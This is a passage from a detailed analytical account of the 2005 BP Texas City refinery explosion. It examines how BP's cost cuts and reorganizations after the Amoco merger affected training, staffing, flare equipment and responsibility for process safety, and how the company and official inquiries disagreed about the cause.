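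Written records link the training cuts to the 25 percent order. Texas City's cost reduction plan for 1999 included closing the central training organization, limiting the training that board operators received outside their shifts, and stopping for the "short term" all training that OSHA did not require. The refinery later moved many lessons from classrooms to computers. The head of training told investigators that this was "a business decision to minimize costs". The computer lessons mostly tested facts, such as which alarm belonged to which equipment, and taught little about how a unit behaves when something goes wrong.

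By 2003 and 2004, the only training the budget covered was initial job training and the refresher courses that OSHA required. The training coordinator for the isomerization unit and two neighboring units spent about 5 percent of his time on training. He spent the rest standing in for supervisors, working on turnarounds and projects, and scheduling staff.

The department had also asked for simulators since 2000. A simulator lets operators practice a startup and make mistakes safely. BP's Cherry Point refinery had them, as did the BP chemical plant next door to Texas City. In 2001, a safety review proposed either a simulator or regular drills for the board operators who ran the isomerization unit. They got no simulator, and the training records of the board operator on duty on 23 March list a single drill. The head of the department blamed the cost of simulators, and wrote in 2006 that the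 refinery could have equipped every unit with several of them for the cost of the explosion.

The operators' training had not covered comparing flows or the danger of overfilling a tower, so better training would have addressed the mistake the crew made on 23 March. It is less certain that a department of 28 would have provided that training. Amoco's operators had overfilled another tower in the same unit in 1994, before BP made any cuts, and the lesson had not been added to the training by 1999 or afterward. The cuts made it much less likely that anyone would notice the omission and correct it.

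### Board operators

In 1999 the refinery also merged two board operator posts into one, which the CSB attributes to that year's cut in fixed costs. Until then, one operator had controlled the isomerization unit and another a neighboring unit that made aromatics, a group of chemicals that includes benzene. The single operator later took on a third unit, which removed sulfur from naphtha. Merritt dates this to 2001, when the refinery reviewed the change, although the CSB's press release gives 2003.

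Amoco had also considered cutting costs before the merger. In 1994 the consulting firm McKinsey calculated for Amoco that cutting staff at Texas City and Whiting by 18 percent, to match the average of the leanest quarter of refineries, would save $22 million to $33 million. Matching the very leanest would take a 31 percent cut and save $42 million to $61 million. Crews would then be large enough for normal operation, with nobody extra for emergencies or absences. When Amoco reviewed its staffing in 1996, workers worried that minimum crews could not manage the kinds of upsets the refinery had had before.

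The merging of the two posts went through a management of change review, although the 25 percent cut as a whole did not. The reviewers recommended a second operator, but the refinery merged the posts and provided one only for certain steps of a startup. In November 2004, a supervisor of the three units emailed managers that running them safely took two board operators, particularly during upsets. The review had therefore identified the hazard correctly, but managers kept the saving and dropped most of the recommended protection.

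This is the most direct link between the 1999 budget and the control room. On 23 March the board operator was starting up the isomerization unit while also watching two other units that were running. Before 1999, he would have had only the isomerization unit to watch. He would still have seen a false level on his screen, but he would have had much more time to question why nothing was leaving the tower.

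Calling in a second operator for one shift would have cost very little, so a tight budget does not explain why nobody did it. But few people may have been available. Overtime for operators and maintenance workers at the refinery had averaged 27 percent over four years, and the CSB notes that the Baker Panel considered this excessive and a symptom of understaffing.

In July 2004, Texas City's managers gave the head of refining and marketing a strategy for complying with safety and environmental rules. Wherever possible, they would rely on people and procedures instead of buying new hardware. They acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error". The refinery was planning to depend more on its operators after it had cut their number and training.

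### The flare

The refinery went without some hardware, including a flare that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board believed would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. Amoco and BP each had several chances to install one.

In 1991, Amoco's refinery planners proposed eliminating every blowdown stack that vented to the open air. A year later, Amoco decided not to budget for this in its ten-year capital plan because it did not expect regulators to require it in the foreseeable future. It told its refineries to correct the shortcomings themselves. Amoco also did not fund a much larger 1993 project, which would have spent $400 million to give every unit at Texas City a new sewer system and replace all the stacks with flares and knockout drums.

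In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery because nine relief valves on a unit other than the isomerization unit did not discharge to a safe place. It listed a closed system with a flare as an acceptable remedy. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in a settlement in 1994. In 1997 Amoco replaced the isomerization unit's blowdown drum and stack with similar equipment, although its own safety standard called for a flare or a closed system whenever a refinery made a major modification. BP's managers later argued that a like-for-like replacement did not count as a major modification, but the standard contained no such exception.

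In January 2002, BP was planning a flare for the new desulfurization unit. The engineers asked whether the pipe to the flare should be large enough to serve the isomerization unit as well. A smaller pipe that served only the new unit would save $150,000. The refinery manager chose the smaller pipe, citing financial pressure and uncertainty about future regulations. He told staff by email to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".

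The $150,000 was only the saving on the pipe, so it is too low a figure to compare with the 15 deaths. BP would also have needed a much larger drum to connect the isomerization unit safely. The $400 million is too high, because it covered sewers and stacks across the whole refinery. A flare system for this one unit would have cost somewhere between the two.

BP had another chance that summer, when the refinery began a project called Clean Streams to comply with federal limits on benzene, a cancer-causing chemical. Its long-term goals included replacing the blowdown stacks with flares or closed systems. The isomerization unit was one of the first the team looked at because it was due for a turnaround in early 2003. One option was to convert its blowdown drum to a knockout drum and send the vapor to a flare.

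The team rejected this option because it lacked an up-to-date study of the unit's relief valves and so did not know how much the system might have to handle. The refinery should have completed the study by 1993, but budget cuts had postponed it until at least the end of 2004. The team chose a cheaper design that would capture the routine benzene streams and leave the relief valves discharging into the old drum. The estimated cost of the whole Clean Streams project then rose from $6 million to $89 million. In April 2003, managers narrowed the project's purpose to meeting the refinery's yearly limit for benzene waste. The isomerization unit did not need new equipment for that, so they canceled the unit's part of the project.

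The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed BP's decision to a wish "to economize". That is fair, but the law also mattered. Amoco and BP both asked what regulators would require, and neither expected to have to build a flare. By the time of the Clean Streams project, its managers were treating the drum as an environmental problem and did not consider the safety standard that called for the drum's removal.

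Of the three cuts, the decision not to install a flare had the least to do with the merger. Amoco passed up chances to install one in 1992, 1993 and 1997, and there is little reason to think it would have acted differently in 2002. But BP's cuts clearly contributed in one way, because the lack of money for the relief valve study helped rule out the flare when engineers proposed it.

### The cut for 2005

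In late 2004, BP's refining executives ordered another 25 percent cut, from the 2005 budget. This order covered different spending from the 1999 order, though the CSB's summary mentions both in the same sentence. The 1999 order applied to fixed cash costs. The early budget papers for 2005 show a 25 percent reduction in capital spending, including the capital needed for safe operation and for meeting health, safety and environmental rules. Texas City had a separate goal, added in 2004, of cutting its maintenance spending by 25 percent.

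BP's executives thought the Texas City refinery cost too much for what it earned. In 2003, a project team calculated that it provided 10 percent of BP's worldwide refining profits but took 18 percent of the capital that BP's refineries needed to comply with environmental and safety rules. In 2004, however, it made a profit of more than $1 billion, the most of any BP refinery.

This time the business unit leader at Texas City told the executives that the cut was too deep and asked them to restore the money for safety and maintenance. They restored less than half of the cut, so the capital budget was still down by between 12.5 and 25 percent. In February 2005, his managers asked for another $41 million of the cut to be restored in the 2006 budget.

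The tower overflowed less than three months into the 2005 budget year. Replacing equipment usually takes much longer than that, so the 2005 cut probably had little effect on the condition of the isomerization unit. The cut is better evidence of BP's priorities, because the executives ordered it two years after the Retrospective Analysis had linked the refinery's condition to earlier cuts. The business unit leader also said that news of the cut had damaged morale and made employees doubt that managers were sincere about changing the refinery's culture.

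### Why spending rose before the explosion

BP denied that its budgets had caused the accident. Its spokesman, Ronnie Chappell, told The Observer that earlier budget decisions were "not a critical factor", and that the refinery had spent more since 2000 on environmental projects and on keeping its equipment sound. The figures support part of this account, since spending rose after 2000 and the refinery's total maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003–2004.

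The increase in maintenance spending is the best evidence against blaming the explosion on cost cutting, because it came just before the explosion. If spending had still been at its 1999 level when the increase began, the increase would have brought it back to about 78 percent of its 1992 level. Spending had already risen somewhat by then, so the true figure was probably higher.

The total BP spent matters less than what it spent the money on, because emergency repairs raise maintenance spending without maintaining the alarms and transmitters that have not failed yet. The Retrospective Analysis attributed the increases from 2000 to 2002 mainly to budget overruns from "fire-fighting unplanned events", such as repairs after pipes or equipment had failed, and to new energy and environmental projects. The CSB found that breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns also accounted for a significant part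 of the increase in 2003–2004. In March 2004, for example, a furnace pipe ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. An inspector had recommended examining the pipework the year before, but the refinery had not done so.

BP did plan some preventive spending. The 2002 study that prompted the Retrospective Analysis had recommended another $235 million for maintenance, and in 2003 the refinery's managers proposed a five-year program costing $150 million. Most of this was for storage tanks, docks, utilities and the pipes between units. The 2002 study had also recommended a separate assessment of what the process units needed, but BP never carried it out. The isomerization unit would therefore have gained little even if BP had spent the money promptly. BP had spent only a small part of it before 2005.

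At the same time, BP was still telling its refineries to save money. On 17 October 2002, eleven days before the date on the Retrospective Analysis, the vice president for refining wrote that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The manager of the part of Texas City that included the isomerization unit told supervisors not to compromise safety, and also not to start any new training courses.

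Solomon's comparisons showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance in 2004 than refineries of similar size and complexity. BP's managers took this as a sign of inefficiency and set the goal of a 25 percent reduction to close the gap. But a refinery in poor condition can also have high maintenance costs because its equipment keeps breaking. The same comparisons ranked Texas City 79th of 82 refineries in the country for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is not down for maintenance. Texas City may have been wasting money, or it may have been paying for repairs that earlier managers had put off. The Retrospective Analysis favors the second explanation, though both could be true.

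The increase in spending therefore does not clear BP of blame, but it limits how much of the accident the budgets can explain. Some of the failures on 23 March would have cost almost nothing to prevent. Because of the startup schedule, supervisors put off repairing the level transmitter and stopped the alarm checks, and a larger maintenance budget would not necessarily have changed either decision.

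## What organizational records show about leadership turnover and responsibility for process safety

Safety ownership means who is responsible for controlling a major hazard, what authority and budget that person has, and whom they report to. BP changed safety ownership at Texas City four times between the merger and the explosion, usually without formally reviewing how the change would affect process safety. Someone with enough authority would have had to tell supervisors to wait to stop them from starting the isomerization unit with a faulty level transmitter.

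### Amoco's process safety group

Amoco had a large corporate safety organization, including a process safety group in Chicago that reported to the senior vice president who ran Amoco's oil business. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the group issued comprehensive standards and guidelines, including a guide for refineries on complying with the federal process safety rules. Few managers therefore stood between a specialist who thought a refinery was taking too much risk and an executive who could act on the concern.

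BP disbanded the group after the merger and moved corporate functions to London, where a single adviser in the technology department took over process safety. The merged company created about 120 business units, including Texas City, and left most safety work to them and to the divisions above them. Voluntary "committees of practice" replaced Amoco's formal organization, but they mostly shared good practice informally. BP stopped updating Amoco's engineering specifications, although the former Amoco refineries kept using them.

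The CSB concluded that these changes saved money but weakened the process safety function, which no longer reported to senior refining executives. The trailers are probably the best example of the effects. Staff at BP's refineries raised doubts by email about the trailers and about Amoco's workbook for siting them, but nobody in this informal network could withdraw the workbook or order Texas City to stop using it. If Amoco's group had still existed, staff could have sent their objections to people whose job included issuing standards.

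But Amoco's central safety group had not made Texas City safe. The group existed in 1997, when Amoco replaced the refinery's blowdown drum without adding a flare, contrary to Amoco's own standard, and throughout the years in which Amoco cut more than a third of the refinery's fixed spending. BP also replaced ARCO's central safety organization with its own decentralized system, and ARCO's former refineries remained in much better shape than Texas City. Losing the central group probably did the most harm at a refinery that was already run down and had few other safeguards.

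### Reporting lines at the refinery

Texas City also had its own process safety group, which survived the merger. By 2005 it had a manager and four coordinators. They led the hazard studies for every unit, decided which incidents to investigate as process safety incidents, and oversaw the management of change system. The refinery made 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year that needed a review. Unit superintendents did most of the work on each change, but the group's five members still had a great deal to oversee.

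BP moved this group three times in about four years and also moved the isomerization unit to another part of the company and back.

| Period | Who ran the refinery | To whom the process safety group reported | Who managed the isomerization unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A business unit leader, previously Amoco's refinery manager | The chair of the refinery's process safety committee | The refinery |
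| 2000 | A business unit leader | The manager of engineering and inspection | The refinery |
| 2001 to spring 2004 | A refinery manager and then a "performance unit leader", both under the director of the South Houston complex | A shared services group for the whole complex | BP's chemicals business |
| Spring 2004 to March 2005 | A business unit leader, previously the South Houston director | The refinery's health, safety, security and environment department | The refinery |

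The move in 2000 put the group under a manager whose work it had to check. Process safety staff need to know, for example, whether equipment inspections are on time, and may find it awkward to complain about late ones to the person in charge of inspections.

The change in 2001 was much larger. BP combined the refinery with four chemical plants in a complex called South Houston. It had tried this model at Grangemouth in Scotland, where three serious incidents had occurred in 2000. The director of the complex reported to both the refining and the chemicals divisions. From 2002, the head of the refinery reported to both the director and the vice president for refining. The process safety group worked for shared services, alongside human resources and information technology, and no longer reported to anyone who ran a plant. To overrule a refinery manager, the group would probably have had to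 persuade the head of shared services and then the South Houston director.

BP gave the isomerization unit to the chemicals business because the chemical plants used most of its output. The chemicals business was managing the unit in April 2003, when managers canceled the unit's part of the Clean Streams project. Inspectors opened the blowdown drum the same year and found most of its trays had collapsed. They thought the remaining trays were too dangerous to work near, so they stopped the inspection and closed the drum without recommending repairs.

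The transfer made it less clear who should have replaced the drum. The chemicals business managed the unit, while the environmental and process safety staff who might have pressed for a new drum worked for shared services. The refinery got the unit back in April 2004, less than a year before the explosion. These dates do not show that the transfer caused the neglect, since Amoco had also passed up chances to replace the drum with something safer.

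Safety reports also passed through several layers of management between the refinery and the group chief executive. Under BP's policy, business unit leaders were supposed to send the chief executive a yearly report on how well they were meeting BP's safety expectations. In practice, they sent it to the refining vice president's staff, who combined it with reports from other refineries and passed the result to the refining and marketing division. The division then wrote its own report for the chief executive. The 2004 version described "real advancements" in safety and left out that year's three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

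BP knew that its mergers had made the company harder to govern, and in 2003 it issued *Management Framework* to deal with problems caused by rapid growth and the mixing of management cultures. The framework kept the decentralized model, with safety staff at headquarters responsible for only a few tasks, such as writing policy, running audits and supporting mergers and acquisitions. BP revised it in 2004 to give central staff more authority.

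### How often the managers changed

The CSB, citing the Baker Panel, counts nine plant managers at Texas City since 1997, five of them from 2001 to 2003. In its discussion of turnover, the Baker Panel counts eight in the six years before its January 2007 report, with another due to start that month. Over the same six years, BP's Toledo refinery had five and its Whiting refinery had four.

The panel's six years include almost two years after the explosion, so some of the eight managers cannot have contributed to it. Leadership also looks steadier in the CSB's appendix on the site's history than in these totals. Amoco's refinery manager became the business unit leader after the merger and apparently stayed until the end of 2001, by then as director of South Houston. The next director came from London and apparently ran the site until the explosion. If so, only two people held the most senior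 local post in the six years between the merger and the explosion.

Most of the turnover was one level down, among the people who ran the refinery day to day. A new refinery manager took over in 2001 and retired in 2002. A performance unit leader succeeded him and left in June 2004, when BP abolished the post and put the South Houston director in charge of the refinery. The appendix mentions only four people in the two posts from 2001 to 2003, so the count of five must include someone else, perhaps a temporary manager.

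The merger therefore seems to have left the refinery's manager in place, and the rapid changes began about two years later with the South Houston complex. The Baker Panel attributed the turnover less to the managers' performance than to BP's difficulty deciding how to run the refinery and the chemical plants together. That makes the turnover a result of how BP chose to organize what it owned, and only indirectly of the merger.

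The refinery's leaders had hired consultants from the Telos Group to survey the staff, and asked them what made it particularly hard to keep people safe at Texas City. A few weeks before the explosion, the consultants replied in a memo: "We have never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes". They blamed the mergers, BP's habit of moving its managers, and the difficulty of governing an integrated site. The memo is valuable because the consultants wrote it without hindsight. But it records an impression, and the passage that the CSB quotes gives no figures for the organizations they were comparing with Texas City.

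The Baker Panel argued that turnover matters most where other protections are weak. A refinery with good management systems and a strong safety culture can probably lose its manager without much harm, because people keep doing what they did before. If either is missing, safety depends much more on the manager's own abilities and efforts. Each new manager also needs time to earn the workforce's trust and may have different priorities, as employees at Texas City told the panel.

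New managers can also see problems that their predecessors have stopped noticing. The South Houston director who arrived from London found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered the 2002 study that led to the *Retrospective Analysis*. But fixing the problems would have taken years of steady spending, and the refinery managers under him kept changing.

### Why short tenures discourage repairs

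An example with invented figures shows how a short stay can distort a manager's choices. Suppose a manager can save $2 million this year by postponing an inspection of old pipework. Nothing is likely to go wrong for the first two years. After that, the refinery runs an extra 1 percent risk each year of an accident costing $100 million, an expected cost of $1 million a year until someone does the inspection.

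A manager who expects to stay for ten years should pay for the inspection, because postponing it would save $2 million and cost an expected $8 million. A manager who expects to leave after two years gets the whole saving and leaves the risk to a successor. The successor then faces the same choice, but paying for the overdue work would also make their first budget look worse than their predecessor's last one.

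BP's pay system made this problem worse. Managers' bonuses depended partly on yearly targets in their performance contracts. Financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight, while health, safety and environmental targets together usually counted for less than 20 percent. Two people who had run Texas City left to lead other BP refineries, one at the end of 2001 and the other in June 2004, before anyone could know the long-term results of their decisions.

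The Baker Panel pointed out that cutting inspections, tests or maintenance saves money at once but may do no visible harm for many years. BP usually heard of no problems soon after it reorganized or cut jobs, so it assumed that its refineries still had the people they needed. A manager could postpone a repair, see no harm and sincerely conclude that the repair had not been urgent.

The evidence that this happened at Texas City is circumstantial, consisting of incentives and dates. Budget orders from London could explain many of the same decisions, and a manager with ten years in the job would also have received them. The study of the unit's relief valves, due by 1993 and still unfinished in March 2005, is a good test. Several managers in a row had left it to their successors. It was already more than five years late when BP took over, so turnover under BP may have prolonged the delay but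 did not start it.

Managers might take more care over distant risks if they expected to answer for them later. After the explosion, BP dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors and put the plant manager on paid leave. When the Baker Panel reported, it understood that BP had not dismissed or disciplined anyone else in the refinery's management, although BP was still investigating. Browne's bonus for 2005 was 40 percent lower than for 2004 despite record financial results, and the panel inferred that the board had penalized him at least partly for the accident. Bonuses for senior refining and marketing executives averaged 13 percent less than those for their peers in BP's other divisions.

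### Who could object

In 2006 the Baker Panel found BP's process safety specialists spread across at least five functions and posts, including group technology, refining technology and a new safety and operations function. It called them "a number of weak process safety voices" because they seemed unable to influence important decisions about the US refineries. Three executives, who were also responsible for budgets and profits, made most of those decisions: the chief executive of refining and marketing, the vice president for refining, and the vice president for refining in North America. No process safety specialist of similar rank took part, so these executives had to argue for both safety and savings.

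BP had already begun to fix its organization when the panel examined it. The company created some of these posts after the explosion, so process safety probably had even less influence in 2004 than the panel saw in 2006.

BP had also lost many of the experts that a specialist with more influence would have needed to consult. After the merger's job cuts, BP outsourced much of its refining technology work and lost several hundred engineers. Its refining technology staff shrank to as few as 35 people before BP began to rebuild it, and had grown to more than 150 by the time of the panel's report. Experienced employees were also retiring, and BP typically replaced them with much younger people.

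Responsibilities within the refineries were often unclear too. The panel found cases where nobody was clearly responsible for preparing a management of change review, and some workers did not know where process safety belonged in their refinery's organization.

### The reviews BP did not do

BP's rules should have made it examine these changes in advance. Its worldwide safety policy, adopted in 1997, required managers to keep operations safe during organizational changes. Texas City's own procedure also covered such changes and required a hazard analysis for each one. The CSB found that managers discussed safety informally when they changed leaders or structures but generally did not carry out the formal review, except when they merged the board operator posts.

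The 2002 study of the refinery recommended applying these reviews to changes in people and organization. BP broke up the South Houston complex less than two years later, and managers again assessed the effect on safety only informally.

The refinery's procedure was probably also badly suited to reviewing corporate reorganizations. The superintendent in charge of a group of units had to authorize each change. That makes sense for a new valve, but a superintendent could hardly refuse to authorize a reorganization ordered by executives in London. A review of a corporate decision isn't much use unless it involves the people who can change that decision.

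In a 2002 article on mergers, Philley argued that a company's culture and its senior managers' standards determine how far it goes beyond the legal minimum, so a merger can lower standards at a plant even if nobody decides to lower them. The CSB applied his analysis to Texas City and concluded that the reorganizations had made the refinery less able to manage process safety, lowered employees' motivation, and tended to make managers less accountable.

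Philley's article is about mergers in general, so it does not prove that any of this happened at BP. But he published it three years before the explosion, so BP could have known about these risks beforehand.

### How a review works

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, published a method for reviewing organizational changes in July 2003. It covers mergers, downsizing, changes of key personnel, and decisions to centralize or decentralize work. It also applies to changes made at corporate level, such as new reporting lines or a loss of engineering expertise. The method has three steps:

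1. **Getting organized.** The company adopts a policy and a clear procedure, and makes senior managers accountable for the safety of the change.
2. **Assessing the risks.** Before the change, the company works out its direct and indirect effects on the control of major hazards.
3. **Implementing and monitoring.** The company makes the change and checks whether the new arrangements work.

BP could not have used this method in 1999. But since 1993 the American chemical industry's guidelines had recommended reviewing organizational changes, and since 1997 BP's own policy had required the company to manage such changes safely. It is therefore reasonable to ask what a review of the decision to disband Amoco's process safety group would have involved.

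BP would first have had to make someone accountable for the decision. That person could not have been a refinery manager, because the decision affected every former Amoco refinery. The head of refining and marketing had the necessary authority. However, BP and Amoco had told investors that managers' pay would depend on delivering the merger savings, so BP would also have needed a reviewer whose pay did not depend on them.

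The reviewer could then have listed what Amoco's organization did and asked who would do it afterward.

| What Amoco had | What replaced it | What the reviewer should have asked |
|---|---|---|
| A process safety group reporting to a senior vice president | One adviser in the technology department in London | Who can object to a budget cut before executives approve it? |
| Engineering specifications that the company kept up to date | The same specifications, with nobody updating them | Who corrects a specification that turns out to be wrong? |
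| A formal corporate safety organization | Voluntary committees | Who has to act when a refinery reports a danger? |

A reviewer could also see what the new structure lacked by working through a particular case, without imagining an explosion or thinking of trailers. Suppose an engineer at Whiting discovers that one of Amoco's standards underestimates a danger. Under the old structure, the engineer could write to Chicago, where the process safety group could check the claim and send every refinery a corrected standard. Under the new one, the engineer could write to the adviser in London or raise the matter with a voluntary committee. But nobody was issuing corrections to Amoco's standards any more, so each refinery would decide for itself whether to act.

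BP could have kept the Chicago group until the company had its own standards to replace Amoco's. BP did not issue a worldwide process safety standard until May 2001, more than two years after the merger. Texas City then decided that its existing program met the new standard and changed nothing.

For the monitoring step, BP could have tracked how many specifications were out of date, how long refineries waited for answers to technical questions, and whether the adviser saw proposed budget cuts in time to comment. It could also have agreed in advance to restore some of the posts if the results were poor.

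Later guidance from Britain's Energy Institute, *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change*, gives moving specialists away from a site as an example of a large organizational change, because local staff then have fewer chances to work with them. Chicago was already far from Texas City, though, so reducing a whole group to one adviser probably mattered more than moving the work to London.

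The CSB thought the explosion would have been less likely if BP had reviewed its changes to personnel, policy and organization. This is reasonable, but it assumes managers would have acted on the results. Managers at Texas City had set aside most of the advice from the review of the board operator posts, and a review of the 1999 changes could have failed in the same way. Even then, the review would have given executives a written warning and recorded who decided to ignore it.

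### What the law requires

In March 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board issued recommendation R9, which asked OSHA to amend its process safety rule to require companies to carry out a management of change review for any organizational change that might affect process safety. The recommendation covered mergers, reorganizations, downsizing, changes in staffing levels or staff experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts.

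OSHA had not done this 18 years later. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published in March 2025, lists R9 as the only one of the investigation's 26 recommendations still open. The CSB classed OSHA's response as unacceptable and was still asking OSHA to make the change in its next revision of the rule.

In a companion recommendation, R10, the CSB asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers that writes industry guidance, for guidelines on mergers, budgets, personnel changes and staffing during startups. In 2013 the Center published a book on managing process safety during organizational change, and the CSB considers the recommendation successfully closed. But the guidelines are voluntary. BP belonged to the Center before the explosion and had good guidelines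 of its own, so a lack of written advice was not its main problem.

California's refinery safety rule, which took effect in 2017, goes further than federal rules by requiring a review before a refinery makes lasting staffing cuts or adds substantially to employees' duties. A rule like this would have applied to the merging of the board operator posts. It might not have applied to the disbanding of Amoco's group, because those jobs were at a corporate office, not a refinery.

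British regulators address headquarters decisions more directly. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* lists the 2003 method as core guidance for sites with major accident hazards. Operators of these sites must show that they have identified and assessed the direct and indirect effects of organizational changes, including those made at corporate level.

Between the explosion and the Baker Panel's report, BP began using a formal management of change review when it considered replacing a refinery's plant manager. It also said that the new managers at Texas City and Toledo would stay for at least five years.

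## Where company inquiries, prosecutions and scholars disagree about the cause

BP, the CSB and the Baker Panel agreed on most of what happened on 23 March 2005. They disagreed mainly about which earlier decisions counted as causes, partly because they had different jobs. People deciding whom to dismiss tend to look for broken rules, while those writing recommendations also look for harmful decisions that no rule covered.

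### BP's first inquiry

BP published an interim report in May 2005. Ross Pillari, president of its American subsidiary, BP Products North America, told reporters that the explosion would not have happened if the six operators and one supervisor assigned to the startup had done their jobs. BP published the final version, *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), on 9 December. It is usually called the Mogford report, after John Mogford, the BP executive who led the investigation.

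Mogford's team identified four "critical factors", without which the explosion would not have happened or would have done much less harm. These were the release of liquid from the overfilled tower, the crew's departures from the startup procedure, the position of the trailers, and the open blowdown stack.

The best evidence for blaming the crew is how they handled the outlet valve. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, the team concluded that there would have been no accident if the crew had let liquid out of the tower as soon as they restarted the feed. The control system also recorded temperatures at different heights in the tower that showed the liquid rising, which gave some evidence of its true level.

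But the same reasoning also points to the trailers and the missing flare, which were not the crew's doing. Mogford's team thought BP could have connected the tower to a flare in 1995, 1997 or 2002, though Amoco still owned the refinery in 1995 and 1997. Earlier crews had also departed from the procedure by routinely overfilling the tower.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) similarly objected that BP stressed procedures after the explosion, when managers at Texas City had not stressed them before it, according to the NZ Herald. In a CSB press release, investigator Mark Kaszniak called procedures "the least reliable safeguard to prevent process accidents."

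The Mogford report is more useful on the merger than Pillari's remarks suggest. One of the five underlying causes it lists is that "many changes in a complex organization" had left responsibilities unclear and the workforce confused about its roles. The passage does not single out the merger, but it shows that, more than a year before the CSB published its final report, BP's own investigators thought reorganization had contributed. None of the five causes mentions money, so the main disagreement between BP and the CSB was about cost cutting.

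Mogford's team was also more cautious about evidence. When a claim rested only on interviews, the team looked for corroboration from at least two people. It declined to attribute any particular action to fatigue, which the CSB thought had probably contributed. It also found no evidence that anyone had knowingly put others at risk, though this leaves open whether managers should have recognized the danger.

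### The managers BP held accountable

BP then asked a team of executives and lawyers to decide which managers should answer for the explosion. Wilhelm Bonse-Geuking, a senior refining executive from BP's European business, led the work, and the team finished its report in February 2007. The Bonse report, officially the "Management Accountability Project", sorted managers into four tiers. According to EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007), the team put four people in the top tier:

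- Mike Hoffman, the group vice president for refining
- Pat Gower, the vice president for US refining
- Don Parus, who ran the Texas City refinery
- Willie Willis, who managed the part of the refinery that included the isomerization unit

The team recommended that BP end their employment "on fair and just terms". Hoffman had already resigned by the time the report became public. The Associated Press' *BP Report Says Four Top Managers Accountable For 2005 Texas City Plant* reported some of the team's reasons: Gower had not made the necessary changes although he knew of problems such as unreported fires and leaks, and Parus had emphasized personal safety over process safety.

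The record on Parus is mixed. As the refinery's director, he ordered the 2002 study of its condition and asked his superiors in late 2004 to restore money for safety. But the placement of the trailers and the missing safety review before the startup were failures inside his refinery, and neither would have cost much to fix.

In a separate report, the team put John Manzoni, the head of refining and marketing, in the second tier. It said he had given process safety a lower priority than commercial matters and should have done more to reduce the risks long before the explosion. But it also said his conduct "did not contribute to the fundamental root causes". These statements are hard to reconcile unless "root causes" means only mistakes made at the unit, because failing to reduce the risk would otherwise count as contributing to it.

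The team seems to have used the term in roughly that way. It endorsed BP's dismissal of six refinery workers and wrote that mistakes by the unit's staff were "at the root of the explosion". After its report came out, BP's spokesman said that none of the management failures described in it had caused the accident. BP was therefore willing to hold managers accountable for running the refinery badly, but denied that this had caused the explosion.

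The Bonse report says less about the merger. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the team found that nobody had maintained the refinery properly for some years before 2002, a period that probably includes both Amoco's and BP's ownership. The team also blamed Manzoni for a "muddled" organization. Both findings are closer to the CSB's account than to BP's public position.

BP meant to keep the report confidential. Brent Coon, a lawyer for many of the injured workers, went to court to obtain it, and on 18 April 2007 Judge Susan Criss in Galveston ruled that it was not confidential. BP's appeal failed. The report became public on 3 May, two days after Browne resigned over an unrelated matter, and Coon posted it online.

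The final report's wording is less reliable than its list of names. Bonse-Geuking testified that early drafts contained a finding of negligence and the statement that executives "ignored" process safety. The final version used "inattention" and "failed to appreciate" instead. Oil Change International's *BP Explosion Report 'Toned Down'* (2007), which summarizes a Financial Times story for the campaign group, is the source for this account. He said the team had removed "emotional elements" to make the report more convincing, but he had signed it without checking every change or finding out who made the changes. The newspaper noted that the softer words appeared to limit BP's legal liability.

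### Whether BP withheld money for safety

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board included two failures by BP's executives among the root causes of the explosion. They had not provided enough resources to prevent major accidents, and they had not made sure that anyone evaluated how major organizational changes would affect safety.

The Baker Panel was more cautious about the role of money. It said it had not found enough evidence to tell whether BP had ever "intentionally withheld resources" from safety work in order to save money. The panel also said it did not mean to suggest that BP had deliberately underinvested.

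This statement neither accuses BP nor clears it, but others read more into the panel's report. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *CSB, Baker Commission Reports Confirm BP Cost-Cutting Jeopardized Worker Safety* (2007) treated the two inquiries as agreeing about cost cutting. Foley (2007), in *Browne leadership lambasted over Texas safety lapses*, reported that the panel had condemned Browne for a leadership failure that contributed to the explosion. The panel did criticize Browne's leadership, but its charter left determining the cause of the explosion to the CSB.

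Much of the difference comes from the word "intentionally", which concerns what executives knew and meant. The CSB was asking whether BP had spent enough and how its cuts had affected training, staffing and equipment. Executives can leave a refinery short of money without realizing that they are making it dangerous, so the CSB could be right that resources were inadequate even if the panel was right not to call the shortage deliberate. The panel itself concluded that BP had not always provided the resources its refineries needed for strong process safety.

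The panel also did not see the refineries' specific budget requests or the amounts they received, so it could not tell which requests BP had reduced or rejected. BP sorted capital requests into groups for legal compliance, long-term operation and commercial opportunities, but had no group specifically for safety.

BP's group vice president for refining told the panel that he had never seen BP fail to give a refinery the money to fix a known safety problem, but he acknowledged that some refineries had received too little investment. The panel wondered whether plant managers had missed the need for more money, had asked for less because they thought their superiors wanted that, or had expected rewards for cutting costs. It could not tell, partly because most of the managers from 2000 to 2004 had left their posts.

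According to the CSB, Parus saw the need for money at Texas City in late 2004 and asked for it, but BP restored only part of it. That is hard to reconcile with the vice president's account, although the CSB does not connect the shortfall to a particular hazard. The 2002 decision to save $150,000 on the flare pipe is a clearer case of someone rejecting safer equipment because of its price. But a refinery manager made that decision, and he may have believed that the old drum was safe enough.

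### BP and Browne on cost cutting

Snow (2006), in *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, reported BP's fullest public defense. Citing BP's own investigation, company spokesman Chappell said budgets were not a critical factor. He also said that the refinery's maintenance spending had risen 40 percent in five years and was above the industry average per barrel processed.

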